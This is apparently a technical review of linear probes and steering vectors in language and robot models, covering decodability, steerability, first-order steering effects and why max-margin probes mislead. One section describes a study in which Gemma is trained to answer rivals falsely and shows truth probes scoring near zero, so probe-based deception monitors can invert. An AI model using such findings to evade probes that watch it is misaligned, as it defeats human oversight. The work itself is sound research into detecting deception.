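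The low score with the labels "black" and "white" did not rule out a linear code for the same board with different labels. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

### Weak and strong decodability

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot using camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. They used the probes to predict task progress, defined as the fraction of the episode remaining. Because progress is a number, not a class, they scored the probes by R², the share of the variance in progress that a probe explains. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0.

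They call a concept *weakly decodable* if a linear probe predicts it on new data from the training distribution. They call it *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when someone changes the input in a way that changes the correct answer. Suppose a probe is trained to predict the height of the object named in the instruction, and that object is always a red mug during training. A probe that always predicts the height of the red mug would pass the test for weak decodability but fail when the instruction named a blue bowl.

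The probe at the first layer (layer 0) of π0.5's language backbone predicted progress with an R² of 0.95. The experimenters changed the fruit named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, but kept the images the same. The probe's output hardly changed, so it was probably using the images alone.

Bhardwaj and colleagues next trained a probe at layer 10 on both original and altered instructions, labelling every altered example as having made no progress. This probe's output did respond to the instruction, but its R² on the original instructions was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, but the evidence is indirect by their own definition, because they tested the probe on the same kind of change it was trained on. The result does show that a linear probe at layer 10 can detect the mismatch between instruction and scene.

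It is also unclear which concept the labels described. When the experimenters changed the fruit in the instruction and let the robot act, it still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. The layer-0 probe may therefore have tracked progress on the task the robot was doing, and failed only to track progress on the task in the instruction.

Testing the probes on new tasks also changed the distribution. Probes trained on a single task had an average R² of about 0.05 on the other tasks. The average rose to about 0.37 with three training tasks and levelled off as more were added, although the best combination of eight tasks reached about 0.85.

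### When truth coincides with another label

A change of distribution can also invert a probe's nearly perfect score. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should give the true bit to a user who claims to be an ally and the opposite bit to one who claims to be a rival. Each prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, so the letter in the answer does not reveal the bit.

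With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials receives the same labels whether it is meant to detect truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it answered falsely in every rival trial tested. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still linearly decodable, and the near-zero score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice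 as many examples, so the comparison does not measure how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

Aliasing does not determine which label a probe will follow on new inputs. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer regardless of the true bit, probes trained on ally trials had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. Two probes on the same model can also give opposite results. Jayabahu tried different system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and compared a probe retrained for each prompt with one trained only on a reference prompt. For one prompt, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. As with any separable sample, many directions fitted the ally trials, and nothing in those trials favoured one that would also work on rival trials.

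The truth probes that failed on negated statements fit this pattern. Jayabahu cites a 2024 finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training set separates the two.

In the main game the prompt contains the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas a bit given in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence that the probe was not simply reading a copy of the prompt in the queue version. But probes trained on the original game and applied without retraining scored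 as low as 0.282 on the queue version, so the direction that tracked truth in one game did not reliably track it in the other.

The direction that gave the better readout was worse for steering. Jayabahu added the direction learned from both kinds of trial to the activations of the Gemma model that always answered rivals falsely. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. In a Gemma model that had only received instructions to deceive rivals, he measured how often it answered truthfully when the bit was 1. As he varied the steering strength at layer 32, this rate ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 with the direction learned from both kinds of trial, and from 0.161 to 0.929 with the direction learned from ally trials alone. Neither direction made the model more truthful in general, because the rate for a bit of 0 stayed at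 or near zero almost throughout. The larger effect may therefore have been a push towards answering 1. In a Qwen model, the direction learned from both kinds of trial did raise the rate for a bit of 1, to 0.569 at a strength of 2.18 times a typical activation.

### When a correlated signal is enough

Someone who only wants an alarm may not care whether a probe reads the concept or something correlated with it. For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their layer-0 probe's output with the progress expected at each point in the episode and raised an alarm when the robot fell too far behind. They tested the alarm by disturbing the camera images with noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches. It detected disturbed episodes with an AUROC of 0.960, although the probe had never trained on a disturbed image. The best competing detector, which had trained on labelled examples of other disturbances,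 scored 0.894. On new tasks the competitor did better, scoring 0.917 against the probe's 0.851.

This works only while the correlation holds in the cases the alarm is supposed to catch. A robot that loses its way makes no visible progress, so a probe that estimates progress from images can detect the problem. The same probe could not detect a robot making good progress on the wrong task, because the probe's output did not depend on the instruction.

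If we know that a probe's correlation is reversed, we can flip its sign, which turns an AUROC of 0.006 into 0.994. But flipping the sign would make the probes that scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the models with constant answers worse than chance, and we can't tell from accuracy on ally trials whether to flip it. We could tell from labelled rival trials, but as Jayabahu notes, these may not exist for a model that no one has yet caught deceiving.

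## Steerable directions: a causal claim about the rest of the network

Steerability is a claim about the downstream map, so testing it requires measuring the network's output. Let m(x, α) measure how strongly the network shows a behaviour on input x when h + αv replaces h. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) uses questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour, and takes the *logit* of that answer minus the logit of the other as the measure. A token's logit is the score whose exponential is proportional to the token's probability.

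A direction v is steerable for a behaviour, over a stated set of inputs and range of strengths, if m(x, α) is higher on average than m(x, 0) throughout that range, and the increase is larger than control vectors of the same length produce. The claim must also specify the layer and token positions where the experimenter adds v. Because the definition uses an average, a vector can satisfy it and still lower m for many inputs. A useful report also gives the share of inputs for which m rose.

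### What a steering test needs

Adding a long enough vector in almost any direction to a network's activations changes the output. Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of equal length shows how much of its effect comes from the disturbance alone. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three language models with vectors for dozens of behaviours, and another language model scored the resulting text from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points. When a steering vector significantly changed a behaviour it was not meant to target, the median change was 0.20–0.25 points.

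Random vectors are a weak control, however. Most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions barely affect the output, so a vector can outperform them just by pointing in a direction to which the later layers are sensitive. A stricter control is a difference-in-means vector computed from the same activations with shuffled labels and rescaled to the length of the steering vector.

The test also needs several strengths, because any single one may be too weak to have a visible effect or so strong that the text becomes incoherent, even if the vector is good. Tan and colleagues measured the logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope *steerability*.

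Negative strengths help to distinguish a vector that pushes towards the behaviour from one that merely makes the model less certain. Making the model less certain brings the logit difference closer to zero, which looks like successful steering on every input where the difference started below zero. Subtracting such a vector would also bring the difference closer to zero, whereas subtracting a vector that pushes towards the behaviour should push the model away from it.

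For open-ended text, the experimenter must also measure fluency, because broken or repetitive text can contain many of the intended words. Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of strengths at which each vector left the text intact, then tested five strengths within that range.

Finally, the test should measure behaviours that the vector is not supposed to change. Ong and colleagues scored every text on 67 behaviours. Their vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 in two models and for 47 in the third. On average, each of these vectors also significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. About 64% of the variance in the effects lay along a single axis from terse to elaborate answers. A test that measured only initiative could not distinguish a vector for initiative from one for elaborate answers.

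Vectors with this many side effects do not satisfy Park and colleagues' intervention reading, which requires other concepts to stay unchanged. The exact number of side effects is less certain, because it depends on the language model that did the scoring. A second model's scores largely matched the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviours compared.

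### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding v tests whether moving the activation along v is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour, while removing v tests whether the component along v is *necessary* for it. To remove a direction of length 1, the experimenter replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which gives every activation a score of zero along v. Subtracting αv instead lowers every score by the same amount, leaving the differences between inputs unchanged.

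A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose two coordinates h₁ and h₂ both carry a concept. If the behaviour depends on the larger of the two, raising h₁ far enough produces it, but setting h₁ to zero doesn't remove it as long as h₂ still carries the concept. If the behaviour depends on the smaller, setting h₁ to zero removes it, but raising h₁ does nothing when h₂ is zero.

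A steerable direction, as defined here, is sufficient in this sense for the tested inputs, but the network may not normally rely on it. If all activations have large scores along v, removing v by setting those scores to zero moves every activation far from its usual range, which alone may make the behaviour disappear. Replacing each score with the average score avoids this problem.

### The first-order effect of a steering vector

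For a short enough vector, calculus gives the effect of steering. Let z be the list of logits, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Then

z(h + αv) ≈ z(h) + αJv.

Here J is the *Jacobian* of the downstream map. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which token i's logit changes with the jth entry of h. If v is orthogonal to row i, steering along v has no first-order effect on token i's logit, however accurately a probe can read a concept along v.

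At the final vector of a language model, the rows of J are the unembeddings of the tokens. They are the same for every context, and the formula is exact. At earlier layers, J depends on the activation and on the rest of the text.

The formula also explains why side effects can be asymmetric. The effect of behaviour A's vector on behaviour B depends on A's vector and on how sensitive B is to each direction, while the reverse effect depends on B's vector and A's sensitivities. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict this difference. The best similarity measure they tried explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects.

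They had more success by approximating part of the downstream map. They fitted one matrix that predicts activations at a later layer from activations at the steering layer, using only unsteered text. They then applied this matrix to a steering vector and scored the result with a probe for another behaviour. For the top tenth of predicted side effects, this method predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

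### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A higher logit does not always mean a higher probability, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses this fact to split the effect of a steering vector into three factors.

Let pᵢ be the probability of token i before steering, and write g = Jv, so that gᵢ is the change in token i's logit per unit of strength. To first order, the token's probability changes by

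αpᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ pⱼgⱼ.

A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the weighted average ḡ.

Shafran and Geva represent a concept by the tokens that express it. They set rᵢ = 1 for these tokens and rᵢ = 0 for all others, so the sum of rᵢpᵢ is the probability that the next token expresses the concept. Adding up the changes for these tokens gives

α Σ pᵢrᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ) = α Cov(r, g),

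where Cov is the covariance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so the change is

α × σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

The first factor, σ(Jv), is the *capacity* of the direction and does not depend on the concept. It is large if the vector moves the logits of likely tokens by different amounts.

The second factor, σ(r), is the *responsiveness* of the concept and doesn't depend on the vector. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, σ(r) equals √(q(1 − q)), which is largest at q = ½ and approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

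The correlation is called the *alignment* between the vector and the concept. It is positive if the logits that rise most tend to belong to the concept's tokens, and negative if they tend to belong to other tokens.

Suppose the next token can only be "blue", "green" or "red", with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the concept is "green". The table compares three steering vectors that all raise the logit of "green" by 1 per unit of strength.

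| Change in the logits of blue, green, red | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in the probability of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.16 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.87 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The changes in the last column are also per unit of strength. At a strength of 0.1, the first vector raises the probability of "green" from 0.2 to 0.2165, close to the formula's estimate of 0.216. The second vector has no effect because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The third makes "green" less likely because the logit of "blue" rises faster.

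If "green" starts with a probability of only 0.01, its responsiveness is about 0.10. A vector that raises only the logit of "green" must then raise it by 4 to have the same capacity of 0.40. Even then, the probability of "green" rises by only 0.04 per unit of strength.

### What the factors look like in language models

Shafran and Geva measured the factors at five depths in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. Another language model completed 304 sentence openings, once neutrally and once for each concept in a way that expressed it. A token counted as expressing a concept if it occurred in the training completions for that concept and never in the neutral ones, so words that appeared in the concept's completions by chance also counted.

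Shafran and Geva used the activations on these texts to compute a difference-in-means direction and train a linear probe for each concept, model and layer. They scaled all directions to length 1.

Capacity should predict the overall change in the output, whatever the concept. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities before and after steering. For small changes, this divergence is approximately α²/2 times the squared capacity. Shafran and Geva tested this formula on 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128, and it closely matched the measured divergence.

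The square of the capacity can be written as v·Gv, where G = JᵀFJ and F has entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of G measure how sensitive the output is along a set of perpendicular directions. Shafran and Geva summarise them with an *effective dimension*, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective dimension is k.

Its median was 24.8 for Gemma, 47.2 for Llama, 30.1 for Mistral and 23.3 for Qwen, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. A direction with a small eigenvalue still changes the output if the vector is long enough, so Shafran and Geva's conclusion that only a small subspace affects the output is too strong. The sensitive directions also vary with the context, so they may span a much larger space across many contexts.

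Median capacity was 90.4% higher for the difference-in-means directions than for random directions, and 37.6% higher for the probes. Random vectors are therefore a lenient control, because a concept vector can change the output more than a random vector does through its higher capacity alone, even if it is poorly aligned with the concept.

To study responsiveness, Shafran and Geva looked at which tokens became more likely under steering. As long as the text stayed fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely before steering received about 94.5% of the increase in probability. This pattern comes mainly from the context, since random directions produced it too. It is a loose limit on steering, because 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is some 3,200 tokens, which usually include every plausible continuation.

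Shafran and Geva also added difference-in-means vectors to activations from 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in which each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the gain in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the vector made its own concept less likely. To first order, this pattern follows from the formula because the effect is the product of the factors. The experiment adds evidence that the formula still works for vectors of realistic length, and that the factors vary enough between contexts to matter.

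Capacity and alignment can also differ between positions in one text. Shafran and Geva steered towards "green" in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the final position, but alignment was only 0.14 there, against 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The first-order effect was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the final position. When they steered only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect, the combined score for concept and fluency was 44.2% higher on average than when they steered the same number of random positions.

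### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

A linear probe can put weight on directions that help it classify activations but barely affect the network's output. Shafran and Geva tested whether removing these directions makes a probe's readout direction better for steering. For each concept and layer, they averaged G over the training texts and kept the 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They then trained a *causal probe*, a linear probe whose weight vector must lie in the span of these eigenvectors.

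They used the readout directions of both kinds of probe to steer continuations of 16 neutral openings. A language model rated each continuation for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

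Most of the information the ordinary probe used was therefore also available in 128 of several thousand dimensions. The practical benefit is smaller than one would expect from the percentages, because causal probes often steered about as well as difference-in-means vectors, which don't require computing a Jacobian.

### Why one vector for all inputs is a stronger demand

For almost any behaviour and any input, some vector steers the network in the intended direction. Let a(x) be the gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to h on input x. Adding a short vector v to h changes the measure by approximately a(x)·v. If the gradient is not zero, this change is positive when v is a small positive multiple of a(x). We therefore learn almost nothing about how the network represents the behaviour from the fact that each input has an effective vector.

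A single steering vector v must satisfy a(x)·v > 0 for every input x, where a(x) is the gradient. This is the condition for linear separability through the origin, with gradients in place of activations and all labels positive. By Cover's theorem, such a vector exists for any 4,096 gradients in general position in 4,096 dimensions. So even one vector that works on a few hundred inputs is weak evidence, unless its effect is large or it also works on new inputs.

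The effect of a common vector depends on how well the gradients agree, but modest agreement is enough to make it useful. If n gradients of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, the best common vector of length 1 has only 1/√n of the effect that a separate vector for each input would have. For 100 inputs, that is a tenth. If every pair of gradients instead has a cosine of 0.2, a vector of length 1 in their average direction has about √0.2, or 45%, of the effect of a separate vector on each input, even when there are many inputs.

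Shafran and Geva computed the direction with the highest alignment in each of several neutral contexts to see whether the directions agreed. The directions for a given concept were nearly at right angles in early layers, and in later layers their cosine stayed below 0.2 for most of the models. The cosines may exaggerate the disagreement, since two directions can differ mainly in components that barely affect the output.

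They therefore also tested directions from one context in another. In early layers, these directions had less than 10% of the alignment of the direction computed for the second context, and in later layers at most 40%. A fixed vector can still steer on average, but with much less effect than a vector chosen for each input.

### How reliably one vector works across inputs

Tan and colleagues measured this variation in 2024 on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality traits and attitudes, with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they recorded one activation after the answer that showed the behaviour and one after the other answer. Their method, called *Contrastive Activation Addition*, uses the average difference between the two activations as the steering vector.

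Steerability varied widely on every set of questions. In several sets, the vector shifted the model's output the wrong way for almost half of the test questions. Tan and colleagues call such inputs *anti-steerable*.

Which letter labels the answer that shows the behaviour explains part of this variation. Suppose that a vector raises the logit difference in favour of the behaviour by c, but also pushes every answer towards "A" by b. The total effect is c + b when "A" shows the behaviour and c − b when "B" does. If each letter shows the behaviour in half of the questions, the average effect is still c. But if b is larger than c, the vector lowers the logit difference in the half where "B" shows the behaviour.

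Tan and colleagues assigned the answer letters at random so that the vector would not simply encode "A" versus "B". Even so, how steerable a question was often depended on which letter marked the answer showing the behaviour, and on whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". The preferred letter differed between behaviours. These biases explained much of the variance in steerability on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

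They also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, and a few failed. The vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem in practice because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

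Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated the causes in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of the same sets. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

One possible cause is that the standard method records activations after the model has read an answer letter, but the test adds the vector while the model is still choosing one. Braun and colleagues compared seven types of training prompt, including some that avoided this mismatch. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no type was clearly better than the others, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the main cause.

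Two properties of the training activations did predict how well a vector worked. The first was how closely the activation differences for individual questions matched the direction of their average, which is the steering vector. The second was the distance between the two classes' means along that vector, in standard deviations. Sets with higher values had larger average effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

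Vector length may explain part of the relationship with average effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, found that the more steerable sets also had larger activation differences. Averaging large differences that point the same way gives a longer vector, and the experiments added each vector at its original length, so the more steerable sets received a larger change to their activations. To first order, length cannot explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way, because lengthening a vector does not change the sign of its effect.

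Braun also found that complete linear separation of the two classes did not make the behaviour steerable. Even in sets that were hard to steer, linear discriminant analysis found a direction that completely separated the positive from the negative activations, although the classes overlapped along the steering vector. Cover's theorem predicts such separation even with random labels, because each set had only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and the thesis measured separation on the same activations it used to find the direction.

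Both of Braun's studies used one model and multiple-choice questions, but steering has been unreliable in other settings too. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

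## Which claims follow from which: proofs and small examples

Is evidence for one of the three claims ever enough to establish another? Four possible inferences cover the main cases:

1. A concept that is linearly separable on a distribution is also linearly decodable on it. This is true.
2. A concept that is linearly decodable on a distribution is also linearly separable on it. This is false.
3. If a concept is separable or decodable, the direction that reads it is steerable. This is false.
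4. If a direction is steerable for a concept, the concept is separable or decodable. This is false.

Inference 1 holds because if a hyperplane separates the classes, their means must differ. The two overlapping bell curves are a counterexample to inference 2. A network with two coordinates is enough to refute the other two inferences.

### A two-coordinate counterexample

Suppose the upstream map turns each statement into the activation h = (My, 0), where M > 0 and y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The downstream map outputs z = h₂, which we can read as the logit of TRUE minus the logit of FALSE.

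A probe with the readout direction (1, 0) classifies every statement correctly, with margin M. All activations have length M, so the ratio of margin to radius is 1, the largest possible value. But adding α(1, 0) changes the activation to (My + α, 0), and z stays at 0 for every α. This refutes inference 3. A larger margin would not change z, because M does not appear in its formula.

Adding α(0, 1) raises z by α on every input, whereas adding random vectors of the same length has no effect on z on average. The direction (0, 1) is therefore steerable, but every statement scores 0 along it, so the score can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

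Truth is still decodable in this network along the first coordinate. To refute inference 4, we replace My with a coin toss r unrelated to truth, so that h = (r, 0). The class means are now equal and no linear probe beats a constant guess under a convex loss, but adding (0, 1) still raises z. Conversely, if we keep h = (My, 0) but make the output constant, truth is perfectly separable and no direction is steerable.

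In the original network, the four combinations of reading and steering all occur:

| Direction | Its score separates true from false | Change in z per unit of strength | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | 0 | readable only |
| (0, 1) | no | +1 | steerable only |
| (1, 1) | yes | +1 | both |
| (0, −1) | no | −1 | neither |

The direction (1, 1) is the most likely to mislead a researcher. It would pass both tests, because its first coordinate separates the classes perfectly and its second steers the output. But the network does not use truth at all, and its output is 0 for every statement. Copying the activation of a true statement into the run on a false one would reveal this, because z would not change.

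Both coordinates could plausibly occur in a real network. Networks can carry information that later layers ignore, and sometimes we want it ignored. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. For the second coordinate, a weight on an input that stays constant during training acts like an intercept. Training can give that weight whatever value the intercept needs, and no training example shows what happens when the input varies.

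### Why the readout direction can be the wrong one to add

Even if the network uses a concept that a probe can read, adding the probe's readout direction may not work. Three vectors matter here: the encoding direction e, the readout direction w, and the gradient a of the behaviour measure with respect to h. To first order:

- w·e is the change in the probe's score when the concept changes by one unit and everything else stays the same.
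- a·e is the change in behaviour when the concept changes in this way.
- a·w is the change in behaviour when an experimenter adds w.

The probe reads the concept if w·e is positive, and the network uses it in the intended direction if a·e is positive. These two facts together don't determine the sign of a·w, because w and a can each be within 90 degrees of e and still be more than 90 degrees apart. We can be sure that a·w is positive only if the angles that w and a make with e add up to less than 90 degrees.

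For example, suppose the activation is

h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1),

where s encodes truth and n is an unrelated nuisance, such as how formal the sentence is. The coordinates are then h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n. The readout direction (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because it subtracts the nuisance. But as a steering vector it equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1. Adding the encoding direction (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves n alone.

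If the behaviour depends on both truth and the nuisance, the difference can reverse the result. Let the measure be m = h₁ + 2h₂, which equals s + 3n. The network uses truth, since raising s by 1 with n fixed raises m by 1. But adding the readout direction lowers m by 1, because it adds 2 through truth and subtracts 3 through the nuisance.

### From readout weights to an encoding direction

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes an example in which one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so the two weights are equal in size. A surgeon who used large weights to locate the brain signal could therefore operate in the wrong place.

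They show how to convert the weights. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, with everything centred at zero, and let ŝ = w·h be the probe's score. We look for a vector e such that h = eŝ + ε, where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Σw on the left and e times the variance of ŝ on the right, so

e = Σw / (w·Σw).

If s and n are uncorrelated in the example, with variances σ² and τ², then

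Σ = [σ² + τ², τ²; τ², τ²], where the semicolon separates the rows.

Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (σ², 0), and dividing by the variance of the score, σ², gives (1, 0). This is the correct encoding direction however strong the nuisance is.

Of all the vectors that raise the probe's score by 1 when added to an activation, w divided by its squared length is the shortest. The vector e is the shortest when length is measured relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction, so adding e changes the activation in ways that are more typical of the data.

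This partly solves the problem of having many separating directions. If u is at right angles to all the activations, then Σu = 0, so the formula gives the same encoding direction for w, w + 3u and w − 3u. Haufe and colleagues report that the converted vectors are more stable than the weights, even across recordings from one person in one session.

The weights can be misleading even without an exact cancellation. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first coordinate differs on average. The coordinates are negatively correlated within each class, and the optimal linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative coordinate as on the informative one. This raises the correlation between score and label to 0.92, from 0.83 with the first coordinate alone. The readout direction is 63 degrees away from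 the difference between the means.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels in which the signal made up 10% of the data and a single distractor 60%. Without regularisation, the classifiers' weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true encoding direction. Two kinds of regularisation raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

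For a least-squares probe, the conversion gives a vector proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label. With two classes, this is the difference-in-means direction. Marks and Tegmark's *mass-mean probe* reverses the conversion, starting from the difference-in-means direction. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, it uses the covariance matrix to correct for interference from features that are not orthogonal to truth. The original difference-in-means vector is then used for steering and the corrected vector for reading.

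### What the conversion assumes

The formula gives the true encoding direction only if the probe's score is uncorrelated with everything else that affects the activations. Suppose s and n both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The weights (1, −1) still recover s exactly, but the formula now gives (1.5, 0.5), which raises s by 1 and n by 0.5. If m = s + 3n, adding this vector raises m by 2.5, of which 1.5 comes from the nuisance n. Correlation distorts the difference-in-means direction in the same way. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated processes.

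*Navigating Neural Space* applies the method to probes for neural networks. In its two-dimensional simulation (2022), the signal lay along (1, 0). As the experimenters rotated a distractor's direction, the probe's weights turned away from the distractor, while the converted vector stayed aligned with the signal. The signal and distractor were independent by design, which is the favourable case for the conversion.

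The readout direction w and the encoding direction Σw coincide, up to scale, when w is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ. They coincide for every w only if Σ is proportional to the identity, which means the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues require only that the coordinates be uncorrelated, which isn't quite enough. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the readout direction (1, 1) corresponds to the encoding direction (100, 1).

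Even when the concepts are independent, the direction in which an activation moves when a concept changes can differ from the normal vector of the separating hyperplane. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes these two vectors for the truth value of a statement, and gives lack of correlation with other features as the condition under which they are equal. In the example with s and n, the two features can be independent and the vectors still differ, because the nuisance enters along (1, 1), which is not orthogonal to (1, 0). Marks and Tegmark also note that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when no other feature is correlated with truth.

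A weaker link between the readout and difference-in-means directions holds in general. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) proves that when the classes overlap and their means differ, the weights of a fitted logistic regression make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference in means. When the classes do not overlap, the same is true of every separating direction. But the angle can be very close to 90 degrees. If the nuisance enters along (10, 1), the weights that recover s are (1, −10), which are 84 degrees from the difference in means, (1, 0).

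### Why a large margin does not help

The normal vector of the maximum-margin hyperplane can depend heavily on features that have nothing to do with the concept, so maximising the margin does not guarantee that this vector represents the concept itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) identifies the normal vector of a separating hyperplane with the "truth direction" and chooses a support vector machine because it maximises the margin.

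In this example, four statements are represented by points whose first coordinate encodes truth and whose second encodes an unrelated feature, such as tense. The true statements are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the false ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates true from false with a margin of 1. Tense has the same average in both classes, so it is uncorrelated with truth. Even so, the max-margin direction is (1, 1)/√2, which gives both coordinates equal weight and puts all four statements at a distance of √2 from the hyperplane. The difference in means is (4, 0), which points along the truth coordinate. Applying the covariance formula to (1, 1) also gives a multiple of (1, 0).

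Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a general result of this kind. They make three assumptions that seem to favour a clean probe, together with one about correlation:

- The activations are fixed and centred, and the hyperplane passes through the origin.
- The concept's features and the other features occupy separate coordinates.
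- The concept's features alone linearly separate the classes.
- Take the max-margin probe that uses only the concept's features, and call the activations nearest to its hyperplane the *margin points*. The other features alone also linearly separate the margin points by class.

Under these assumptions, the max-margin probe on all coordinates puts nonzero weight on the other features, even though they cannot improve its accuracy.

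To prove this, start from the clean probe, with a weight vector of length 1 and margin γ. Tilt it by a small angle θ towards a unit vector in the other coordinates that classifies the margin points correctly. If β > 0 is a margin point's distance along this vector on its correct side, its distance from the hyperplane changes from γ to

γ cos θ + β sin θ.

For small θ, the cosine term reduces each margin point's distance from the boundary by an amount proportional to θ², while the sine term increases it by an amount proportional to θ, so every margin point ends up farther than γ from the boundary. All other activations were already farther than γ, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe has a larger margin than the clean probe, so the clean probe cannot be the max-margin one.

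If the concept has only one coordinate, the condition on the margin points is also necessary. Any tilt reduces each margin point's distance along that coordinate, so the other features must offset that reduction at every margin point.

Kumar and colleagues call this condition spurious correlation, but it holds in the example with four statements even though tense and truth are uncorrelated overall. It is easy to satisfy with real-valued activations because usually only a few points lie exactly on the margin, and by Cover's theorem, thousands of other coordinates can separate a few points in general position under any labelling. A max-margin probe on a language model will therefore almost always put some weight on unrelated features.

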